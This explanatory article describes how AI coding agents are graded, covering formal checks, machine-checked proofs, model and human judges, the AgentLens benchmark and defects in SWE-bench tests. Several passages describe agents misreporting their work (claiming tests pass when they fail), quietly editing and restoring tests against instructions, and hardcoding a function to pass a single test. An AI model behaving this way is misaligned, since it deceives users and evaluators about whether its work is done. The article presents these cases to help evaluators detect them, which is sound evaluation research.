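# Combining formal verification with human and model review in the evaluation of AI coding agents

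## What does grading a coding agent involve, and what counts as formal verification?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next action, until it stops or reaches a limit on time or cost. Developers use such agents to fix bugs, add features and write tests. An evaluator grades an agent by giving it a task in a controlled copy of a software project, then applying some procedure to decide whether the work is correct.

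The grader can be a program that runs the code or compares files, a person who reads the work, or a second language model that reads it instead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a mix of all three as typical. A program can establish that a test passed, while a reader may be judging whether the code is maintainable. Some benchmark builders use the term "formal verification" differently from researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically.

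### One run, from request to verdict

Suppose a small Python project keeps a list of customer numbers and has an unfinished function, `unique_sorted`. The task description reads: "Make `unique_sorted` return the numbers in ascending order with duplicates removed. Do not change the tests."

The evaluation harness, the software that runs the evaluation, sets up a fresh copy of the repository (the project's files and their version history) and passes the request to the agent. The copy has to be fresh because files left over from an earlier attempt could reveal the answer. The agent opens the source file, reads the existing tests, writes code, runs the tests, fixes an error and runs them again. It ends with a message to the user describing what it did. The submitted change, called a patch or diff, is the difference between the repository at the start and at the end.

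SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark built from real issue reports in Python projects. To grade an agent, the harness runs the project's test suite on the agent's version of the code. The agent passes only if the tests that failed before its changes now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. Model output varies between attempts, so evaluators usually run the same task several times.

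A trajectory is the full record of one run. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls, file edits and command executions, its attempts to check its own work, its final response and the final state of the repository. The final response can misreport the state of the repository. For example, an agent may say that all tests pass when two fail, and a grader that reads only the response will miss the error.

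A grader, in the broad sense, is anything that issues a verdict on a run. It compares the work with a specification, which states what the code must do. The request above is an informal specification, written in English. A formal specification states the requirement in a language with exact rules, such as Dafny or Lean. Tests also convey a requirement, but only through examples, so a reader has to infer the general rule.

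A grader can pass work that does not do what the user asked for, which is a false acceptance, or fail work that does, which is a false rejection. The customer-number request could easily produce a false rejection, because it doesn't say whether the function should return a new list or rearrange the old one. If a hidden test checks the old list, an agent that sensibly returned a new one will fail. The fault then lies in the task. To avoid such faults, Anthropic proposes that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict. If they would disagree, the count of a grader's errors depends on whose verdict is used.

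### Two meanings of "formal verification"

Podivilov and colleagues use "formal verification" for any objective check that a program can carry out. Their benchmark's formal verifiers run test suites, search files or messages for a text pattern, compare a command's output with the expected result, run static analysis (which looks for errors in code without executing it), and confirm that the agent changed the right files and no others. Each applies a rule set before the run. "Formal check" is a clearer name for them.

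Formal-methods researchers reserve the term for something much stronger. In the proof-based evaluation that Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, advocate, each task carries a formal specification, and the submission must include a proof, checkable by machine, that the code satisfies it on every input. Write *P* for the precondition, which says what inputs the function must handle, and *Q* for the postcondition, which says what its output must be like. A machine-checked proof that a function *f* is correct then establishes:

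for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

A suite of twenty tests shows at most that *Q* holds for twenty values of *x*. Running a proof checker is a formal check in the wide sense, since the checker follows a fixed rule, but most formal checks involve no proof. Benchmark results can therefore be called formally verified even when they come only from running tests.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and proof artifacts, which are annotations that never execute and serve only to get the program through verification. Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus, which verifies Rust code, translate the claim that the code meets its specification into logical formulas for an automated solver called Z3. They accept the program if Z3 establishes that no permitted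 input makes the code violate its specification. SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language, also relies on automated solvers. In Lean, a programming language and theorem prover, the proof is a formal object checked by a small program called the kernel, so nobody has to trust the person, script or language model that produced it.

Rejection carries much less information than acceptance, because a solver may give up without an answer, and correct code may arrive with a proof that has a gap in it. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". Acceptance is only as good as the specification. According to Lean's reference manual, the system can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement the author intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier's acceptance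 and the specification's fidelity to the request as separate properties. In the extreme case, the specification is vacuous, meaning it is so weak that wrong code satisfies it.

### People and models as reviewers

No fixed rule can check much of what users want from a coding agent. No one can write a test for whether documentation is helpful or whether a project's maintainers will still understand a fix next year, so evaluators leave these questions to reviewers.

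In human review, a person reads the code, the trajectory or the task itself. Reading the task is important because it can reveal that the tests demand something the description never mentioned. Reviewers may be specialists who assess every run, or developers who spot-check a sample. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the standard for calibrating model graders, but expert judgment is slow and expensive. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *From Code to Courtroom* that reviewers need specialized practical knowledge and that fatigue lowers the quality of their verdicts.

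A model judge is a language model that scores or labels an agent's work. He et al. describe it as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference such as a known good solution. The type may be pointwise (score one submission), pairwise (say which of two is better) or listwise (rank several). The function returns a result and can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

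Evaluators usually pay too little attention to which item they give the judge. A judge that receives the trajectory might notice that the agent misreported its test results, which it couldn't do from the diff alone. A model judge doesn't run the code unless the evaluator has given it the tools to do so. It reads the submission and gives a judgment, which may change if it reads the same submission again.

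### Outcome and process

Any of these graders can look at the outcome of a run, meaning the state in which the agent left the repository, or at the process that led there. The two can merit different grades, because an agent may reach a good result after accidentally deleting a file and restoring it, or follow every instruction carefully and still produce code that fails.

Anthropic recommends that evaluators generally grade the outcome rather than the steps an agent took. It considers the common impulse to require specific tool calls in a set order too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly recommends checking whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem safely, rather than enforcing a sequence of tools.

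The word "safely" makes the process relevant again. Users care about some of the steps an agent takes, not only the result, and developers who work with an agent all day experience every step. Podivilov and colleagues argue for scoring the process separately because an agent can pass a narrow check while skipping validation it should have done or misreporting the final state. These positions conflict less than they appear to. Whether the agent runs the tests before or after reading the source file should not affect its grade. But if the user said not to change the tests, that restriction is part of the task, and breaking it is a failure whatever the final code does.

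### One submission, five graders

Return to the customer numbers, and suppose that the agent submits this:

```python
def unique_sorted(items):
    out = sorted(items)
    i = 0
    while i < len(out) - 1:
        if out[i] == out[i + 1]:
            del out[i + 1]
        i += 1
    return out
```

The function sorts the list, then goes through it and deletes any number equal to the one before. The index wrongly moves forward even after a deletion, so the function never compares a third copy of a number with the first. For example, it returns [2, 2] for the input [2, 2, 2].

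The project's **unit test** calls the function on [3, 1, 3, 2] and expects [1, 2, 3]. The submission returns that and passes, which is a false acceptance. A test with three equal numbers would have exposed the bug, but the test's writer would have had to think of that case. A failing test gives the developer a concrete input to work from. Unit tests also run the actual Python code in its actual setting.

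**A machine-checked proof.** A formal specification for this function needs two clauses. The output must be strictly increasing, which covers both sorting and removing duplicates, and a number must appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input. No valid proof can exist for the submitted code, because its output [2, 2] is not strictly increasing. If the agent repairs the loop so that the index advances only when nothing was deleted, the verifier will probably still need a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant would be that the list remains sorted, holds the same set of numbers as the input, and is already strictly increasing up to position *i*. If the proof then succeeds, the function never returns an output that violates either clause, whatever the input.

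If the second clause said only that every number in the output must come from the input, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. The proof also has limits that rewording the two clauses would not remove. It does not establish whether the agent followed the instruction about the test files. It also does not distinguish between methods, just as bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same sorting specification in an example from Zhao and colleagues. Finally, it applies to a version of the function written in a language such as Dafny, so the evaluator must also trust the translation into Python.

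**A check on changed files** compares the repository before and after the run. Only the source file differs, so the submission passes despite the bug. If the agent had deleted a line from a test, the check would always have caught it. But a rule that covers only the tests folder misses a change to a settings file elsewhere that makes the test runner skip a test. A rule that permits changes to only one file catches that change, but it also fails an agent that helpfully added a line to the project's change log. Neither rule detects an agent that edited a test during the run and restored it before finishing, which violates the instruction but appears only in the trajectory.

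**A model judge.** Given the request and the diff, a model judge may trace the loop and find the skipped comparison, or it may pass the code because it looks plausible, as it would to many programmers at first glance. Given the whole trajectory, it can also detect the temporary edit to the tests, or a closing message that claims a full test run when the record shows no such command. It offers no guarantee about inputs it did not consider.

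**A human reviewer** reading the same material can catch the same problem or make the same mistake, and the mistake is more likely when they are tired. A developer on the project also has knowledge from outside the record. They may know that the customer list often contains triplicates, or that other code relies on the function leaving the original list unchanged. They may also point out that `sorted(set(items))` does the whole job in one line, which none of the three programmatic graders could detect.

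The graders would split differently if the agent had read the test and written a function that returns [1, 2, 3] when it receives [3, 1, 3, 2] and otherwise returns its input unchanged. The unit test and the check on changed files would both pass. This is an unearned pass, meaning full credit without a genuine solution to the task. The two-clause proof would be impossible, and a human or model reviewer would probably see why within a few seconds.

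## How does a pipeline that pairs formal checks with reviews of behaviour work?

Explyt makes a coding assistant that works inside programming environments such as IntelliJ IDEA. Its developers wanted to know more about each new version than whether it passed the tests, so they built AgentLens, a benchmark that applies both formal checks and model judges to each run. Podivilov and colleagues released it as open source in July 2026, with results for 17 pairings of a model and an agent program, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their output. People design the tasks and read the finished reports but do not grade individual runs.

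*AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, Microsoft and the University of Illinois, May 2026) describes an unrelated system with the same name. This system uses fixed rules, with no model judge, to compare an agent's steps with a graph of earlier successful runs. A "lucky pass" is a run that passes the tests after disorderly work, such as repeated blind retries. A lucky pass is not necessarily unearned, because the final code may still be a genuine solution.

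### Choosing the tasks and the users

Explyt's benchmark has 16 scenarios. To find realistic ones, Podivilov and colleagues interviewed programmers about work they had done that day or the day before. They asked when each person had last done each activity and gave more weight to recent ones.

They then looked for gaps in the scenarios, using conversations from product users who had agreed to anonymous data collection. They reduced each conversation to an anonymous summary, tagged it by language, technology, type of task and application area, and grouped similar sets of tags with a standard clustering algorithm. When a large group had no matching scenario, a programmer picked a suitable open-source project, drafted a scenario with the coding assistant's help and revised it. The groups included writing unit tests, moving old database logic into Java, and tidying API documentation.

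*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) draws on 4,782 agent sessions collected from engineers using JetBrains programming environments, such as IntelliJ IDEA. In the longer sessions, users moved between questions about the code, planning, review and refactoring. Three public collections of sessions showed markedly different patterns, so Titov argues that a benchmark should specify the use it is meant to represent instead of claiming to be realistic in general. Explyt's benchmark has a fairly clear target, the everyday Java work of people like its own users, but its 16 scenarios are too few to reproduce the proportions of different tasks in that work.

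A language model plays the user, with a goal, rules for answering questions, and a persona. The default persona is relaxed and intervenes only when something has clearly gone wrong. The "toxic" persona is mildly frustrated and sometimes rude, but never gives deliberately misleading instructions. Each scenario runs once with each persona, which gives 32 trajectories per agent. The two runs of a scenario are not independent tests, since an agent that cannot do the work for one persona will probably fail with the other.

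Simulated users make runs easier to repeat but less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations between users and tool-using agents. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Giving a simulated user a rude persona may make it object more, but it can still fail to notice a mistake.

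Favouritism is harder to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four suites of quality checks on a simulated user altered to give one agent kinder feedback. All four missed the alteration, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Podivilov and colleagues do not report comparing their simulated users with real developers, but they instruct the judges to take the simulated user's behaviour as given and not to blame the agent for it.

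### One task, from first message to formal result

Explyt (2026) followed one scenario through the pipeline in a post introducing the benchmark. The repository is Klaw, an open-source Java application for managing access to the data-streaming system Apache Kafka. The simulated user wants unit tests for a class that handles roles and permissions. In the opening message, the user sets out a long procedure that requires the agent to work in numbered steps, begin its messages with a set heading and stop at certain points for approval. If the agent asks for requirements, the user supplies a link to a GitHub issue.

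The agent in this example was Explyt's own program running Claude Haiku 4.5. It opened the link and got a "page not found" error, so it carried on from the source code. It wrote a test class, failed several times to run it through the programming environment, and switched to the build tool Maven, which ran 36 tests without a failure. The simulated user then ended the conversation.

Two formal checks then required the project to compile and every test in the new class to pass. The project met both conditions. These checks have a gap because the agent wrote the tests itself, so a class of tests that assert nothing would also pass.

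Other scenarios use checks from a library of 11, which cover test results, text patterns, command output, static analysis and file changes. Some are quite demanding, such as one that compares a file with a reference line by line and another that requires the tests to exercise a minimum share of a given class.

A run passes only if it passes every check attached to its scenario. Let *v*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if run *i* passes check *j* and 0 otherwise. The agent's formal score is then

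*F* = 100 × (1/32) × Σᵢ Πⱼ *v*(*i*, *j*).

The product is 0 if any check fails, so a run that passes four out of five checks adds no more to the score than one that passes none. The detailed report also records the fraction passed. Each complete pass is worth 3.1 points.

### Five judges and their written reviews

Model judges then assess the trajectory on five dimensions. In the published leaderboard the judge was always OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It must choose between 0, 0.5 and 1 for each dimension, which the Pitfalls instructions define as "miserable", "tolerable" and "actually good". The Klaw run received these scores:

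| Dimension | What the judge assesses | Score | Main evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| End Result | Whether the finished work meets the request | 1.0 | All 36 tests passed, but some were shallow |
| Instruction Compliance | Explicit rules, required steps and their order | 0.5 | Wrong tool for the GitHub link, missing headings |
| Pitfalls | Avoidable trouble such as loops or skipped validation | 0.5 | Repeated attempts with an unsuitable test runner |
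| Pleasantness | Clarity, accuracy, brevity and helpfulness | 0.5 | Announced 30 tests, then reported 36 |
| Tool Calls | Choice of tools, correct arguments, recovery from errors | 0.5 | Malformed arguments, then a good recovery |

Each score comes with a short review and up to six lines of evidence. Each line gives an aspect of the run, a severity and a brief quotation from the trajectory. The pipeline condenses the 32 reviews for each dimension into one summary, with numbered links to the places where the problems occurred. In the End Result summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, seven reviews flagged unreliable validation or reporting. In some of those runs, the agent claimed success at the end even though the record contained failed checks.

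The Klaw reviews also describe a weakness that the formal checks could not detect. According to its name, one test verifies that permissions map to the correct true or false values, but it checks only that the result is not empty. The End Result judge described this flaw and still awarded full marks. The run therefore has perfect formal and End Result scores, and a reader learns about the shallow tests only from the review text or the lower Pitfalls score.

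For Pitfalls, the judge must also give each distinct problem 1, 3 or 7 points for low, medium or high severity, and double the points if the problem recurred. The Klaw review lists four medium problems, two of them repeated, so the total burden is 3 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 18. The published instructions contain no rule for converting that total into a score for a single run, so the 0.5 was the judge's own choice.

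The dimensions overlap in practice, so one mistake can lower several scores. The agent's handling of the GitHub link appears in three of the five reviews, as a high-severity fault under Instruction Compliance, a medium one under Pitfalls and a low one under Tool Calls. Its trouble with the test runner also appears in three reviews.

Judges need the agent's trajectory to assess some behaviour, such as whether the agent waited for approval, but the full trajectory appears to help only modestly in finding defects in the code. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model review 339 implementations written by coding agents, with or without the record of how each agent had worked. They measured how many of 882 reference comments the reviewer recovered. A model had generated these comments earlier by comparing the implementations with held-out solutions.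 Access to the full trajectory raised the average from 23.03% to 25.87%, and it helped in only four of six set-ups. Supplying just the agent's messages gave 29.03%, and an organised map with links to the evidence gave 30.35%, the best result, which still missed more than two-thirds of the reference comments. The full record evidently contains much that distracts a reviewer.

### Comparing two versions overnight

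A three-point scale is too coarse to separate two similar agents, so the pipeline can also compare them directly. A pairwise judge receives both agents' trajectories for the same scenario and the two reviews already written for one dimension. It must treat the reviews as its main evidence and consult the trajectories only to confirm details. It returns a whole number from −5 to 5, where a positive number means it judged the second agent better.

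For Pitfalls, the margin depends on the difference between the two agents' burden totals. A difference of 3 or less is a tie, 4 to 6 gives a margin of 1, 7 to 10 gives 2, 11 to 15 gives 3, 16 to 22 gives 4, and anything larger gives 5. The Klaw agent, with its burden of 18, would lose by 3 to a rival with a burden of 6.

Explyt runs this comparison every night and every week on its own assistant. The pipeline compares the current version with an earlier "anchor" run and averages the preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. It then calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the versions were equally good, and notifies the maintainers of statistically significant declines.

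One such report compares Haiku 4.5 in Explyt's program with Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the five judged dimensions, only Pitfalls differed significantly, in favour of Claude Code (0.18, *p* = 0.038). Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The dimensions are related, so the true rate is probably lower, but one borderline result is still weak evidence by itself. The tool records support this result, since 93% of file edits succeeded in Claude Code and only 66% in Explyt's program.

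### The quality index

Podivilov and colleagues combine the formal score and the five judge scores into a quality index, which is their unweighted mean:

*Q* = (*F* + End Result + Instruction Compliance + Pitfalls + Pleasantness + Tool Calls) / 6.

All six are on a scale from 0 to 100. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the calculation is

*Q* = (90.6 + 80 + 62 + 55 + 75 + 58) / 6 = 70.1.

Explyt's post describes the index as a mean of the judge scores alone, but its worked figure of 58.17 for Haiku 4.5 comes out only if the formal score is included. These are selected rows from the July 2026 leaderboard:

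| Rank | Agent program and model | Index | Formal | End | Instr. | Pitfalls | Pleas. | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explyt, Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 94 | 75 | 64 | 92 | 83 |
| 2 | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 91 | 69 | 58 | 78 | 80 |
| 3 | Explyt, GPT-5.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | Explyt, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 66 | 62 | 56 | 73 | 83 |
| 5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1 | 90.6 | 80 | 62 | 55 | 75 | 58 |
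| 7 | Explyt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.8 | 87.5 | 73 | 50 | 50 | 66 | 62 |
| 9 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 63.6 | 84.4 | 78 | 58 | 48 | 58 | 55 |
| 11 | Explyt, Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 | 72 | 55 | 47 | 47 | 53 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 29 of 32 runs, the highest formal score of all 17 entries, but it ranks fifth. The entry just above it runs the same model in Explyt's program and passed only 26. Claude Code also leads that entry by 14 points on End Result and 2 on Pleasantness, but it trails by 25 on Tool Calls and 1 on Pitfalls. These deficits offset all its leads, so the index puts the two entries level. A developer who cares mainly about the delivered code would choose Claude Code here, while one who has to watch the agent work might not.

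The six scores are weighted equally, but those that vary more have more influence on the ranking. Excluding one entry that had technical trouble, formal scores range from 62.5 to 90.6 and Pleasantness scores from 36 to 92. The gap between the best and worst agents therefore accounts for up to 4.7 index points on the formal checks and 9.3 on Pleasantness.

### Repeating runs, swapping order, changing judges

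Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent through the whole benchmark five times to measure how much the index changes by chance. They chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model hosted on their own machines, because it was good enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to show variation. The index averaged 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94.

If other agents vary by the same amount, the difference between two agents' single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The gap of 0.1 between the two Sonnet entries could therefore easily be chance, while the gap of 5.3 between the two Opus entries is unlikely to be. These figures cover only repeated runs on the same 16 scenarios, and a different set of 16 could change the scores much more.

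The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index, Pitfalls for 18.1% and End Result for 16.2%. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona, 15 passed the formal checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 had mixed results. The total stayed steady despite this variation. Those 16 combinations are half the benchmark, although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points".

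Most of this instability probably comes from the agent, which may or may not reach a working solution on a borderline task. The experiment does not measure the judge's consistency separately, because every repetition produced new trajectories. To measure it, Explyt would have to submit the same trajectories to the judge several times.

Pairwise judges may also prefer whichever agent they read about first. Podivilov and colleagues tested this by swapping the order. Let *s*(*A*, *B*) be the advantage of the second agent when *A* comes first. If order has no influence, *s*(*B*, *A*) = −*s*(*A*, *B*), so half the sum of the two scores measures the effect of order, and half their difference measures the stable preference. When Opus 4.7 was compared with Haiku 4.5 on Pleasantness, the score was −0.50 with Opus first and 0.52 with Haiku first, which gives a stable preference of 0.51 for Opus and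 an order effect of 0.01. No order effect in the two pairs they tested exceeded 0.04.

The order in which the agents are presented can have little effect on the judge, because it works mainly from reviews that it did not write and that considered each agent alone. Swapping the order cannot reveal mistakes in those reviews, since the same mistakes are present both times. The figures are also averages, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

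The choice of judge mattered more. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same trajectories, and each had produced half of them. They picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other's family. On pleasantness, the most subjective dimension, there were 11 comparisons in which each judge favoured its own family and none in which each favoured the other's.

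Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias affected close comparisons but not the overall winner. Using GPT-5.4 for every leaderboard entry keeps the standard constant, but it doesn't remove a possible bias toward OpenAI's models. That bias could affect the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in Explyt's program, but it cannot explain why Opus 4.7 came first.

### Do the six scores measure different things?

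Across 15 systems, every pair of scores is positively correlated. Pitfalls has a linear correlation of 0.96 with Pleasantness and 0.93 with Instruction Compliance. The formal score correlates less strongly with the judged dimensions, at 0.40 to 0.69. The close agreement among the judge scores has at least two possible explanations. Better agents may be better at everything, or a single judge model's overall impression of a trajectory may influence all five of its scores.

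Podivilov and colleagues tried to remove the influence of general quality by dividing each score by the agent's index. Most of the positive correlations disappeared, and they concluded that the scores carry "largely non-redundant information". The arithmetic doesn't support so strong a conclusion. After the division, an agent's six values always add up to 6, so when one goes up, others must come down. If the six values vary equally, with variance σ² and average correlation *r*, then the variance of their constant sum is

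0 = 6σ² + 30*r*σ²,

which gives *r* = −0.2 whatever the scores measure. The 15 published correlations average −0.16. Their low level is about what the division would produce by itself.

The strongest of them is −0.74, between the formal score and Pleasantness, even though agents that pass more checks tend to be more pleasant to use (the original correlation is +0.66). It is negative because weak agents lose fewer points on formal checks than on Pleasantness, so the formal score makes up a larger share of their total. The formal score is 1.39 times the index for the weak Mimo V2.5 Pro and almost exactly equal to it for Opus 4.7 in Explyt's program. Comparing the scores across individual runs of one agent would better test whether the dimensions are distinct.

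Podivilov and colleagues also compared the index with 11 evaluations reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index correlated most strongly with APEX-Agents-AA, a test of agents, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over seven models. Its correlation with IFBench, which tests instruction following, was −0.41 over at most 11 models, which is surprising because the index includes Instruction Compliance. The researchers take this as evidence that the index captures a distinct kind of quality, needed for long work in a programming environment. With so few models, however, a correlation of −0.41 is compatible with no relation.

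### When the review explains a misleading score

Kimi K2.6 finished last with an index of 28.1, and the Tool Calls reviews identify a specific problem that the index alone doesn't show. In 20 of 21 reviewed runs, the agent sent tools malformed arguments, and in 17 it wrapped them in an extra layer. The tools worked when the arguments arrived without the wrapper.

Podivilov and colleagues attribute the fault to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside model providers. The judge had found the pattern, and people who knew the system identified the cause. OpenRouter may not account for all of the low score, since according to 15 reviews the agent kept resending nearly identical arguments after error messages had listed the missing fields. Still, the score of 28.1 is not a fair measure of the model's programming ability.

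The other case came from a weekly regression run. Explyt's program had a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations) that could crash the agent when it called several tools in parallel. The final answers showed little sign of the fault, but the side-by-side Pitfalls review quoted the error, a `ConcurrentModificationException`, and pointed to the run in which it occurred.

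The score would have misled the maintainers. It was 0.152 in favour of the agent that had crashed (*p* = 0.089), because the other agent had more problems of other kinds. The pipeline also records why each conversation ended, so a simple search for unexpected exceptions could have found the crash too. Reviews are most useful for finding problems that nobody has yet thought to write a rule for.

Reviews can also mislead. The Pitfalls review comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash favours Pro on following the required workflow, by 14 entries to 4, but the Instruction Compliance review of the same pair favours Flash on the sequence of steps, by 14 to 10. Podivilov and colleagues describe Pro's advantage in instruction compliance as statistically significant, but the report in their appendix shows almost no difference on that dimension (*p* = 0.855). Even a fluent explanation that links to evidence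 needs to be checked against the numbers, and sometimes against another explanation.

### Limits of the benchmark and its evidence

The released benchmark covers only Java and is expensive for its size, with some Opus 4.7 runs costing more than $100. Its scores measure a complete system, not just a model. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on Explyt's own machines and 60.6 through OpenRouter, a gap about seven times the standard deviation of repeated runs. Connection speed also affects scores, because each conversation has a time limit and a slow connection leaves less time for work.

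Explyt is also ranking its own product, which takes first place. Three models ran in both Explyt's program and Claude Code. Explyt's program was ahead by 5.3 points with Opus 4.7 and by 0.1 with Sonnet 4.6, but behind by 5.4 with Haiku 4.5, which suggests it has no uniform advantage. However, Explyt chose the scenarios, dimensions and weights while developing its own assistant, and any of these choices could unintentionally favour that assistant. Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer the open code and full reviews as a partial remedy.

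The most serious gap is that Podivilov and colleagues have published no study of how often the judges, which supply five-sixths of the index, agree with people. Their paper mentions small, informal experiments in which a judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but they draw no firm conclusion from them. Explyt's post makes a stronger claim, that the judge's agreement with people is "consistently higher" than agreement between people. Neither the paper nor the post gives figures.

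Such a study is feasible. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built a similar pipeline from real users' sessions. Two people scored each piece of work independently, and a third settled the final score. The model judge did not match these scores well enough at first, but after the researchers rewrote its scoring instructions over several rounds, it reached human-level agreement on several of the 11 dimensions.

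## When do tests give the wrong verdict?

In Explyt's benchmark, a run that fails a single check loses all its formal credit, and SWE-bench applies the same rule to its tests. How fair this rule is depends on the tests. Many benchmarks take their tests from a project's own history, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change. Evaluators then use these tests to grade whatever change an agent proposes, and the tests can fail correct work or pass incorrect work.

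### Grading with another developer's tests

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, in one of 12 Python projects. The project's developers had already resolved the issue through a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before it enters the project. The pull request contains both the fix and tests for it. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests.

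To resolve the task, the agent's code must pass both the tests that the old code failed and the tests that the old code passed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls these fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

A developer who writes a test for a pull request already knows what the fix looks like. The test has to confirm that this fix works, and nobody has much reason to check whether it would accept a different fix. For example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that one function ignored its `copy` argument. The developers decided to retire the argument, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they had settled on in the pull request's discussion, including two version numbers. An agent that read only the issue might sensibly make the argument work, but it would fail the test.

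OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for problems of this kind. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI used the most severe label, a deliberately cautious rule that probably discarded some sound tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within individual levels of difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

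### Four kinds of defect

Faults remained after this screening. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorted them into four main categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts.

**Overly strict tests** accept only one way of doing the requested work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of classes. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned in the issue. If an agent adds the feature without a function of that name, the test file fails to load and the agent gets no credit, which is a false rejection.

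**Underspecified prompts**, which leave out part of the work that the tests check, also cause false rejections. A pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

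A hidden test can be fair. *Relic* (2026) states the rule as "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a task asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files, an evaluator can fairly test it on a JSON file the agent has never seen. If the task asks for JSON and CSV, a test that needs YAML, a third file format, adds a requirement that the task didn't state.

**Low-coverage tests** check too little of the request and so cause false acceptances. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, requires changing the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation token and no email address. The tests supply an email address whenever they register someone, so they never check the main request.

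**Misleading prompts** point the agent toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Another SWE-Bench Pro task involves the "is not one of" operator in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers first implemented the operator by mistake as "is one of", and the benchmark took its tests from that version. To pass, the operator must therefore return "false" when it checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4. An agent that follows the description fails, and one that reproduces the bug can pass, so this task can produce both kinds of error.

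### How common are the defects?

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

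They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The flaw was overly strict tests in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, tests of unstated functionality in 18.8%, and other problems in 5.1%.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the sample, which consisted of tasks that o3 tended to fail. Unfair tests make models fail, so such a sample is bound to contain unusually many of them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. The sample also missed most tests that are too lenient, since o3 would normally have passed them.

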